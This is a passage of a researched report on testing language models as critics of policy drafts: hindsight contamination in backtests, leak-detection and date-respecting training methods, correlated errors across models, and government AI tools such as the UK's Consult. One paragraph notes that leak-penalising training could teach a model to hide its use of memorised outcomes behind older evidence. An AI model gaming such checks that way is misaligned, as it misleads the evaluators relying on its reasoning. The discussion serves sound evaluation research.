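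The simulation is a less reliable guide to how many firms would declare. In that invented output, 26 of 40 firms (65%) declared. If all 40 are copies of one model, face the same $4 million cost and choose the option with the lower expected cost, then once the drafters have closed the loophole, none will declare at an audit rate of 24% and all will at 26%. Real firms have different costs. If those were spread evenly between $1 million and $7 million, half the firms would declare at an audit rate of 25% and 90% at a rate of 40%. The drafters would therefore learn more from a survey of what declaring would cost each firm than from running the simulation a thousand times. Firms also act on the audit rate they expect, which may be far from the real one.

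The simulated firms might not follow the arithmetic. Models that contribute to a pool when there is no risk might also declare when there are no audits, and the drafters could wrongly conclude that B doesn't need a regulator. To check for this, they should tell the agents to care only about profit and run the game with the audit rate set to zero. Any firm that still declares is not responding to audits. A real firm might declare out of respect for the law, but this test only checks how the model behaves. The drafters should also repeat the game with a different story, a different order of options, and models from several developers.

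If the results hold up under those checks, they can help the drafters decide what to study first. If, in every version, an exemption for research centres reduces declarations more than a smaller fine does, the exemption deserves a closer look, starting with who could claim it. That result still wouldn't justify telling a minister to expect 65% compliance. To estimate the compliance rate, B's regulator could announce a higher audit rate for a randomly chosen half of the firms and compare how many in each half declare.

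## Can a model critic be tested on past policies?

Drafters deciding how far to trust a model critic could first try it on plans whose results they already know. They would give it an old treaty, or one of the dated proposals in DOCKETBench, ask for objections, and see whether it raised the problems that later occurred. This kind of test, called a backtest, takes an afternoon, so drafters don't have to wait the ten years a new treaty may take to fail.

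Testing a model critic on past policies is difficult because the model has probably read about what happened. Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2019 two states agreed to limit a dangerous kind of laboratory, and that their agreement collapsed in 2022 when a journalist found a laboratory that one of them had never declared. A drafter now pastes in the 2019 text, and the model's first objection is that inspectors can visit only declared sites. The model's training text contains years of articles explaining that the agreement failed for this reason, so its apparent foresight is the result of hindsight contamination. The drafter can't detect this from the objection alone, because a careful reader in 2019 could have written the same sentence.

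Memorised text can contaminate a model's prediction even if none of it is about the exact question. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a 2020 headline reporting both that Kodak would get a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs and that its shares had tripled. A model asked to predict the effect of such a loan may just repeat the association between the loan and the rise in shares.

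The choice of cases can also give the answer away. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, a critic that always predicts disaster will get a perfect score if drafters backtest it only on famous failures, so they need to include policies that worked.

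A test on past policies can reveal a poor critic even if the model saw the outcomes in training. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the effects of 40 past policies, all from published studies prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data. The models were right in 79.6% of 8,000 answers, with accuracy ranging from 67.6% for GPT-4.1 to 96.3% for GPT-5.2. They were right only 39% of the time about a well-known study, which found that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made more of them late. A high score on such a test may reflect memory, but a low score is evidence against the model because it failed even though its training data probably included the answer.

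### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the other 276 after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the models could follow this instruction, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

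The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a forecast with probability *p*, it is

*B* = (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A model that gives an 80% chance that a treaty will collapse scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the category that includes treaties. One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Despite the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and listed the parliaments that had ratified.

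Most leaks were harder to see. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events. Yet these models did better on the older questions by 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Reading a critic's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for hindsight.

The newer questions were not much harder, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. But memorized answers may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after the models' cutoffs. Four of them did better on the earlier questions, because models have more background information about events near their cutoffs. Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from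 late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text did not, scored 0.204. DeepSeek may have memorized the answers or just had more information about that autumn, and either would give a critic hindsight in a test on a 2019 treaty.

A faint memory of the outcome is enough to spoil a test. Suppose a model without hindsight would give a 40% chance to a collapse that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. In general, moving a fraction *w* of the way to the truth reduces the Brier score by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)². Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document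 that stated the outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04.

### Tracing leaks to individual claims

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in a model's written reasoning. Their software splits the reasoning into claims and determines when each became public. It then reruns the forecast with different subsets of the claims to measure how much each one changes the answer. A claim's weight is its Shapley value, the average change it causes across all the orders in which the claims could be added. The leakage score is the share of the total weight from claims that became public after the cutoff.

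One test question, set on 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model's reasoning contained seven claims. Three described events in August, which the model was allowed to use. The other four were leaked, meaning they relied on information from after the question's date. Three of these described a settlement with the regulator, which the model dated to late August although it happened on 29 September, and one gave the size of the fine. The leaked claims accounted for 46% of the total weight.

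The researchers also built TimeSPEC, which searches for older evidence, throws out leaked claims, searches again, and answers using only the claims that pass. The table shows results for the model Qwen3.5-35B on three tasks. Each cell gives the leakage score, then accuracy in brackets on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Task | Told the date only | Date-limited search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares at the start of Covid-19 | 26.0% (0.704) | 73.3% (0.724) | 12.2% (0.613) |
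| Basketball salaries | 58.5% (0.635) | 61.7% (0.889) | 12.8% (0.695) |
| US Supreme Court cases | 11.7% (0.815) | 32.5% (0.835) | 5.9% (0.818) |

Limiting a search by date made leaks of later information worse. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. A critic in a backtest should therefore not have access to ordinary web search.

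Removing leaks reduced accuracy most where people at the time had little relevant information. Nobody ranking shares on 1 December 2019 could have known about the pandemic, while Supreme Court cases depend largely on older law. Removing leaks should therefore reduce accuracy less for objections that follow from a treaty's text than for predictions about a future government.

The method has a serious weakness as a test of critics, because it examines only what the model writes. "Inspectors can visit only declared sites" was true of the 2019 agreement on the day the states signed it, so it would pass every date check, even if the model chose it from 50 possible objections because it remembered the scandal. The method also needs up to 1,200 reruns for one answer, and the researchers have not yet extended it to open-ended writing such as a list of objections.

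### Training a model to respect a date

In *TEMPO*, two of the same researchers then tried to train the habit into the model (Zhang and Stadie, 2026). The model writes a group of answers to a question about the past, each with a list of dated evidence. If any answer in the group uses evidence from after the cutoff, the reward for each answer depends only on its number of leaked claims: 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. The model can earn rewards for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a leaked claim.

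The researchers trained two Qwen models on tasks involving stocks, salaries and court cases. The proportion of leaked claims fell from 2.1–12.7% to 0.6–3.7%, and accuracy rose in five of the six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, the newer model's score for ranking stocks fell from 0.690 to 0.630, probably because it had been relying on memory. TimeSPEC leaked even less in five of the six, but unlike a TEMPO model, it has to search and check claims for every new answer.

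TEMPO could also train a model to hide its use of memorized outcomes, because a model that has memorized how a case ended gets the full score if it supports the right answer with old evidence. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the trained models were predicting rather than recalling, because their accuracy was higher than accuracy on recent questions that the models couldn't have read about. But only the untrained models were tested on the recent questions, and those questions may have been harder. Running the trained models on them would be a better test.

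The method also needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to Claude or GPT. It took roughly 900 to 1,200 training cases per task, each with a cutoff date and a known result, and there are far fewer arms control treaties than that.

### Models that have read only old text

A model can't have memorized an outcome if its training text ends before the outcome. Researchers have built several such models. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of small models, one for each cutoff year. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained on text from before 1931. A historian could ask talkie for objections to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, and its training text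 should contain nothing about the wars that followed.

In practice, some later knowledge gets into the training data. According to Luo and colleagues, talkie could correctly name who was US president in 1936. Libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to old books, and editors add credits. Developers also usually teach a model to follow instructions using examples written by modern people or models. Luo's team avoided this by taking the answers in its examples from old documents and allowing only words from the source passage, plus a short list of function words.

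The main drawback is weaker ability. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. If TypewriterLM missed a treaty's fatal flaw, we would learn little about whether GPT-6.2 would have found it.

Old-text models are more useful for measuring how much a modern model remembers. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only the date of a past quarter and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. It measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which random guessing would do half the time. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 60% on quarters from 2012 to 2024, apparently because it had general expectations about dates, so scoring above 50% doesn't prove that a model remembers the answers. But six of seven modern models did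 significantly better than a set of old-text models that couldn't have known the answers.

Drafters could copy this test before running a backtest by giving the critic only the title and date of each old policy and asking how it turned out. If the critic does much better than an old-text model, they should suspect it remembers the cases.

### Disguised and altered cases

Drafters can also hide a case's identity by changing names, places and dates. This takes little work, but the model may still recognise the case from an unusual clause or sequence of events, and the changes can remove information that a good critic needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a company that plans to lay off 10,000 employees, which a reader can't interpret without knowing which company it is. Similarly, whether a state would hide a laboratory depends on which state it is. Placeholders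 can also confuse models. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly named the European country with the most science Nobel laureates, but answered with a placeholder of its own when a code replaced "Europe".

Changing the facts is a better test of whether a model is reciting. League and Dawson connect their Napoleonic games, in which France always invaded Russia, to research in which models did worse on altered versions of familiar tasks, "reciting" more than "reasoning". They propose starting with a scenario that matches the historical record and changing it in steps to find where a model stops following history. They also expect a model with detailed information about the state of the game to be more likely to try something new.

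For the 2019 agreement, the drafters could add a clause that lets inspectors visit any site at a day's notice. A critic that still lists undeclared laboratories first, without saying why the clause would fail, is probably reciting. Each altered version needs careful drafting, since a change to one clause may affect others. The test can catch recitation, but it can't show whether a critic's new objections are right, because the altered agreement never existed.

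### New proposals and sealed predictions

A team can avoid most of these problems by using proposals that appeared after the model's cutoff. Some leakage is still possible, because the model may have read earlier drafts and the arguments about them, and developers' stated cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 could describe a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, once they told it that its cutoff was a month later. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the visit.) The model's release date is a safer limit, but it leaves few cases to test, since few policies succeed or fail within months of a model's release. For now, this approach suits quick outcomes, such as whether an agency changes a clause after receiving comments.

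The cleanest test is to record objections today and score them later. The team would save the proposal, the prompt, the model's version and its answers with a tamper-proof date, so later outcomes could not leak into the answers. Such an archive also helps to test later models. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers about past events with forecasts older GPT models had made at the time. GPT-5.5's advantage shrank by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests that it had memorized some of the earlier outcomes, though only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff.

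Waiting for outcomes takes years, and by then the model that made the predictions will be obsolete. Another problem is that if the team shows a serious objection to the drafters, they may fix the flaw, and the predicted failure won't happen. But keeping the objection sealed means letting them adopt a plan that the team thinks is flawed. A team could avoid this dilemma by sealing predictions only for plans that it has no chance to influence.

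### Which objection was right?

Even without contamination, a policy's failure doesn't show which of its critics was right. Suppose A and B sign their agreement, and B leaves after three years. One critic had warned about undeclared data centres, another about training runs split into stages, and a third about the cost to B's companies. B's government blames A's inspectors, while a diplomat says privately that the new president never liked the treaty. All three critics can claim to have foreseen the collapse, though perhaps none of them did. Even if the agreement lasts for 20 years, a loophole that a critic warned about may be real, and B may never have had a reason to use it.

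Measuring a policy's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes affecting Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. The researchers projected activity from daily data before each change and compared the projection with what happened. They counted a difference of up to 20% as no change, a threshold they chose after seeing how it divided the cases. This produced 40 questions with usable answers, although all 40 depend on the same five events. Treaties are much harder to test this way, since there are few of them and nobody has daily figures on how much each side is cheating. Some of He's answers are also open to dispute, including the finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime.

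Drafters can reduce the problem by having the critic attach an event, a deadline and a probability to each objection. For example, the critic could replace "Verification will be weak", which can't be scored, with "There is a 30% chance that B will refuse an inspection within two years". That prediction would get a Brier score of 0.49 if B refused and 0.09 if it didn't. The method works best for events that everyone can see. If the critic predicts that B will build a secret data centre, and B builds one that nobody finds, the prediction will count as wrong.

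## Do shared models make strategies more alike?

A drafting team can test a model critic on its own plans, but those tests won't show whether other teams' plans have the same gaps. If think tanks, ministries and companies all consult the same few models, they may all repair the same loopholes and overlook the same ones. People who worry about this often run three claims together:

- One model gives much the same answer every time.
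- Models from different developers give similar answers.
- People who use models produce work that is more alike.

Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, a model could give every team the same 20 objections, and the plans would still vary if each team acted on a different three.

### The same advice for every company

The most direct evidence about strategy comes from business. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made models choose between two options on seven questions. The questions were whether a company should explore new opportunities or exploit what it already does well, centralise or decentralise, plan for the short or the long term, compete or collaborate, change radically or in small steps, offer something distinctive or sell a standard product cheaply, and use technology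 to replace workers or to assist them.

Romasanta and colleagues ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). On most of the questions, the models kept choosing the same side, preferring distinctive products, long-term plans and technology that assists workers. The researchers call this preference for fashionable ideas over reasoned ones "trendslop". They attribute it to training text in which words such as "augmentation" have positive associations and words such as "commoditization" have negative ones.

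The researchers varied the company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording of the prompt, which sometimes asked for pros and cons, but neither made much difference. A newsletter, AI Marketing Insights, puts the effect of detailed context at about 11%. *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study from the University of Duisburg-Essen, reports that the models clearly differed only on exploring versus exploiting, where ChatGPT tended to favour exploring. When they weren't forced to choose, the models often recommended doing both.

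The same answer might suit most companies, so uniform answers aren't necessarily bad advice. The small effect of context is more worrying, because a good adviser should sometimes tell a company running out of cash to think about the short term.

The order of the options can also bias a forced choice, as it did in the nuclear benchmark. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a small self-published test, had 42 models choose between ordinary words such as "sweet" and "bitter", and they picked the first word 60.4% of the time.

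Romasanta and colleagues still recommend using models to widen a list of options, and suggest asking a model for strong arguments for the unfashionable choice. The drafters of the A–B agreement could ask for the best case for a treaty that expires after a year, or for A acting alone, and then make the decision themselves.

### How alike the models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested the first two claims with 100 open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

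When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

That comparison overstates how alike the models are, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers from the original study that gave different ideas in reply to the same request. These pairs already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs compared in the original study passed 0.8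 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and had a model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might often choose a river too. The researchers tried to collect human answers but did not use them because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

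*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. Different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's answers did, even after the study controlled for the structure of the responses.

Drafters can reduce the repetition a little by changing the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried telling models, for example, to avoid the metaphor that most models would produce. The strongest instructions cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't judge whether the unusual answers were good.

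### Shared mistakes

Treaty drafters should worry more about whether models make the same mistakes than about whether they use similar metaphors, which do no harm to a treaty. A second model is useful as a critic mainly when it catches what the first one missed.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two large collections. When two models in the 71-model collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the 349-model collection, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers, so better models may not bring more variety.

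The same study simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75^20). Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference. But 20 model critics could similarly all miss the same flaw in a plan.

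### How many critics ten models are worth

Suppose ten critics each have a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If they are identical, so that either all of them find it or none do, the chance is 30%.

Real models fall somewhere between. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation *r*, which is 0 when two critics' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The effective number of critics is then

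*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With ten critics and a correlation *r* of 0.6, the effective number of critics is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more critics hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.7 here.

Several studies have measured how independent models are when they judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were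 equivalent to 3.5.

These studies disagree about whether mixing models from different developers helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's panel the difference was small, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A team therefore can't assume that models from two developers will give independent opinions.

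The formula applies only to averaging judges' errors, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, but a drafter needs just one critic to find a flaw. The chance that at least one does depends on how the critics' overlap arises. In both of the last two rows of this table, the correlation is 0.6 and each critic finds 30% of flaws.

| How the ten critics overlap | Chance that at least one finds a flaw |
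|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% |
| Completely | 30% |
| On 60% of flaws they all give the same answer, and otherwise they work independently | 57% |
| No critic can see 58% of flaws, and each has a 72% chance of finding any of the others | 42% |

Ten overlapping critics therefore find more flaws than one, but the gain is much smaller than it would be with ten independent critics. In the last row, even a thousand critics would find no more than 42% of the flaws.

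Overlapping errors are another reason to keep every objection instead of taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Running the same model again is even less useful against a blind spot, just as weighing again can't reveal the butcher's thumb on the scale, in League and Dawson's image. A different model can expose the blind spot only if it doesn't share it to the same degree. To check whether models share blind spots, a team could give several of them drafts with planted flaws and record which models missed which flaws. It could then calculate the correlation *r* for its own kind of document, since nobody knows whether the correlations found among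 judges apply to critics of plans.

### What people write with a model's help

None of this shows that people who use models converge. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most research on the subject compares text written by AI alone with text written by people alone. In one such comparison, described in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. But a person who uses GPT-4 can reject most of its suggestions.

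In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native speakers of English to write creative metaphors. Some had no AI help, some received AI-generated ideas, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The table shows how close the metaphors were, on average, to the centre of their group. Higher numbers mean more similar work.

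| Writers | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI helps explain the writer's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not measurably when people did. If variety is 1 minus similarity, AI ideas reduced it by about 6% for native speakers and 9% for non-native speakers. This is a modest loss from one round of writing, and nobody knows whether the loss grows as people read each other's AI-assisted work and models train on that work.

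When Dong and Yakura included the written explanations in the comparison, the third group's work also became more alike. The models had made the style more uniform, but not the ideas. Two governance plans that sound alike may therefore propose quite different things.

Independent raters generally gave higher creativity scores to writers who had received AI ideas. This gives writers a reason to accept the ideas even if doing so makes the whole collection less varied. A think tank faces the same incentive, because its funders judge its own report and not the variety of the field. The easiest protection is for people to write down their own ideas before consulting a model. Dong and Yakura cite earlier studies in which using a model after thinking independently preserved more original ideas than starting with one.

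They also tried replacing the writers with personas based on the writers' real backgrounds. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group. The most varied simulated group, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75% as varied as the people who worked without AI. A drafter who consults personas will probably hear a narrower range of views than from the same number of people.

Metaphors are an imperfect guide to policy because a plan also has to work. If every team that reads the A–B agreement adds a right to visit suspected sites, their plans will be both more alike and better.

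### Human strategists are alike too

Defenders of models can reply that strategists already attend the same universities, read the same books and follow the same fashions. The words behind trendslop were popular with managers before any model repeated them. So the variety of strategies made with models should be compared with the variety that exists now, not with what perfectly independent minds would produce.

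Kohli's data allow a rough comparison of human annotators with models. On the same kinds of questions, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. But the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct. Specialists in AI governance could also easily overlap more than these annotators did, because they work in a small field and review each other's drafts.

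The effect also depends on whom a model replaces. A model may add a viewpoint to a team of five lawyers who have never read about arms control inspections, but a ministry that consults one instead of its engineers and former inspectors will lose several viewpoints. Even if 50 teams each add the same model as a critic, the field as a whole gains only one new critic.

### When rivals run the same critic

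State B can give the A–B agreement to the same model that A used. A should therefore assume that B will see every loophole on A's list, including those A decided to leave in.

Shared blind spots help A here. Suppose A's critic and B's critic each have a 30% chance of finding a loophole, and A repairs it if its own critic finds it. The chance that A misses it and B finds it is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two critics' results. That is 21% if the critics are independent, 8% if *r* is 0.6, and zero if they are identical. But A can't count on this lasting, because B can keep looking for years after signing, with newer models and with officials who know its own data centres.

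Similarity does more harm when a strategy works only if the other side doesn't expect it. Kim and colleagues cite a game analysed by Raghavan in 2024, in which players benefit from being both accurate and different from their competitors, so a less accurate model can be the better choice. Similarly, if A uses a public model to plan its response to cheating, B could run the same model and prepare for the response it suggests.

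Both states also lose if their critics miss a danger from outside the agreement. For example, a company might move its training to a third country that has made no commitments. A and B could each report that their models had found no serious problem, and each might take the other's report as confirmation.

### What to measure in published plans

To test whether governance plans are converging, researchers would need an archive of plans that starts before language models became common. They would record what each plan proposes, what it assumes and which objections it answers. They should count these features rather than score how similar the texts are, because models can make the wording uniform without changing the proposals.

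One suitable measure is the effective number that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors, which accounts for how evenly people use each idea. If 100 early plans split evenly among five main mechanisms, such as licences, audits and caps on computation, the effective number is 5. If 80 of 100 later plans use audits and five use each of the other mechanisms, the effective number falls to about 2.2, even though all five mechanisms still appear.

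A fall like that wouldn't prove that models caused it. A new law, a well-publicised accident or a large funder could also push every author towards audits. Researchers could compare teams that adopted models early with similar teams that adopted them late. They would get stronger evidence by giving many teams the same brief and randomly assigning each one to get ideas from a model, use a model only for editing, or work without one.

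Researchers would also have to separate the effect of shared models from the effect of learning, because plans should become more alike as authors discover what works. Shared omissions would be more informative than overall similarity. Experts could list serious problems that came to light after each group of plans appeared, then check how many of the plans had missed the same ones. If teams that used models shared more of these omissions than teams that didn't, the models would be the likely cause.

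## How governments and think tanks use models to review policy

Shared blind spots would do the most harm if governments routinely relied on the same few models to find faults in their plans. Governments use models widely, but nearly all documented uses in policy work save time on reading or writing, and very few involve criticizing a draft. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI that year, about twice as many as in 2024. The total covers every kind of government work, and FedScoop reports that most uses are still being prepared or tested.

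### Searching and summarising

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a programme called Ulysses to summarise bills and related documents for legislative staff, who then check and refine the summaries. According to the OECD, the aim is to cut the work from hours or days to minutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses machine learning to rank scientific papers for its reviews of air-quality standards, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026).

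Mistakes in summarizing a policy can weaken any criticism based on the summary. For example, a critic that reads only the summary can't find problems in a clause that was left out.

### Sorting public comments

Sorting public comments is the best-tested official use of language models. At least seven US agencies report using AI to analyse comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies commenters as supporting or opposing a rule, and another at the Department of Transportation that groups comments and detects their tone. Losing a comment can change a rule, because agencies sometimes copy wording from comments. *DOCKET* found that they copied directly from 11% of the comments linked to provisions they revised and 26% of those linked to provisions they added.

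EPA tells commenters that it may use AI to pick out substantive comments, separate their arguments and summarise them, but that people write the agency's responses. But its list of AI uses includes a pilot in one regional office that uses AI to summarise comments and draft responses. Staff may rewrite those drafts, but a commenter who read only the public statement would not expect AI to draft responses.

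The UK government has published much more about its tool, Consult. The software finds common themes in the answers to each question, officials edit the list of themes, and a language model then assigns themes to every answer. The largest test used a 2025 consultation on disability benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions. In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the labels on 87,738 answers. The developers measured agreement with the F1 score:

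*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is precision and *R* is recall. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer wants A, B and C, then *P* is 1, *R* is 2/3 and *F*₁ is 0.8. Consult's average *F*₁ against a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between pairs of reviewers.

The developers concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, but their study design can't show this. Reviewers saw Consult's labels first and changed the ones they disagreed with, so even a mediocre tool could seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Two people who correct the same labels separately will usually differ more from each other than from the original labels. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of answers. If two reviewers did so independently, both would leave the same answer unchanged only 53% of the time. In practice, pairs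 gave identical labels 65% of the time.

Consult did less well in an earlier and much smaller test. Two policy advisers each labelled the themes in 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided which labels were right. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs Consult, the tool matched the senior colleague's labels 62% of the time, while the advisers matched them 70% to 73%. Consult took three minutes, compared with six hours for a person.

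Consult is better suited to counting common views than to finding rare objections. When the developers checked whether errors changed the ranking of themes, they left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. Reviewers also added about three times as many labels as they removed, and they marked 4.5% of answers as raising something that was not on the list of themes. A former inspector's explanation of how hosts delay a visit could easily be in that 4.5%. In its *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation*, DWP says it kept certain less common themes because they seemed particularly important, but officials can do this only if the software finds those themes.

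The UK government announced in 2025 that officials would soon stop reading every response to major consultations individually. In September 2026 the Consult tool was still being tested on a few live consultations, and its official page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, gives 2027 as the date for a wider release. According to *Insights*, the developers' index of their evaluations, when DSIT tried the underlying software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff still had to read all of them to write the report. English councils have tested a similar tool, PlanAI, on responses to local plans. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI was useful for large volumes of responses but worked best with professional oversight.

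Opponents in the Italian Senate can delay a bill by filing huge numbers of amendments. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that the Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag possible delaying tactics, so that staff can compare the substance faster. Anyone assessing the software would need to know how often it wrongly flags a serious amendment as a delaying tactic.

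### Drafting rules and laws

Drafting has attracted bolder promises and much less testing. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that "we want good enough" rather than a perfect or even a very good rule. His target, according to Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, was to get a draft to the White House's regulatory reviewers within 30 days. (Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking.)

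The United Arab Emirates announced a broader plan in April 2025. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to suggest regular changes to the law. The government promised that this would speed up legislation by as much as 70%, a figure that isn't based on measured results. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) points out that drafting rarely delays a law, since most of the time goes to bargaining and amendments. A drafting tool might therefore save little time.

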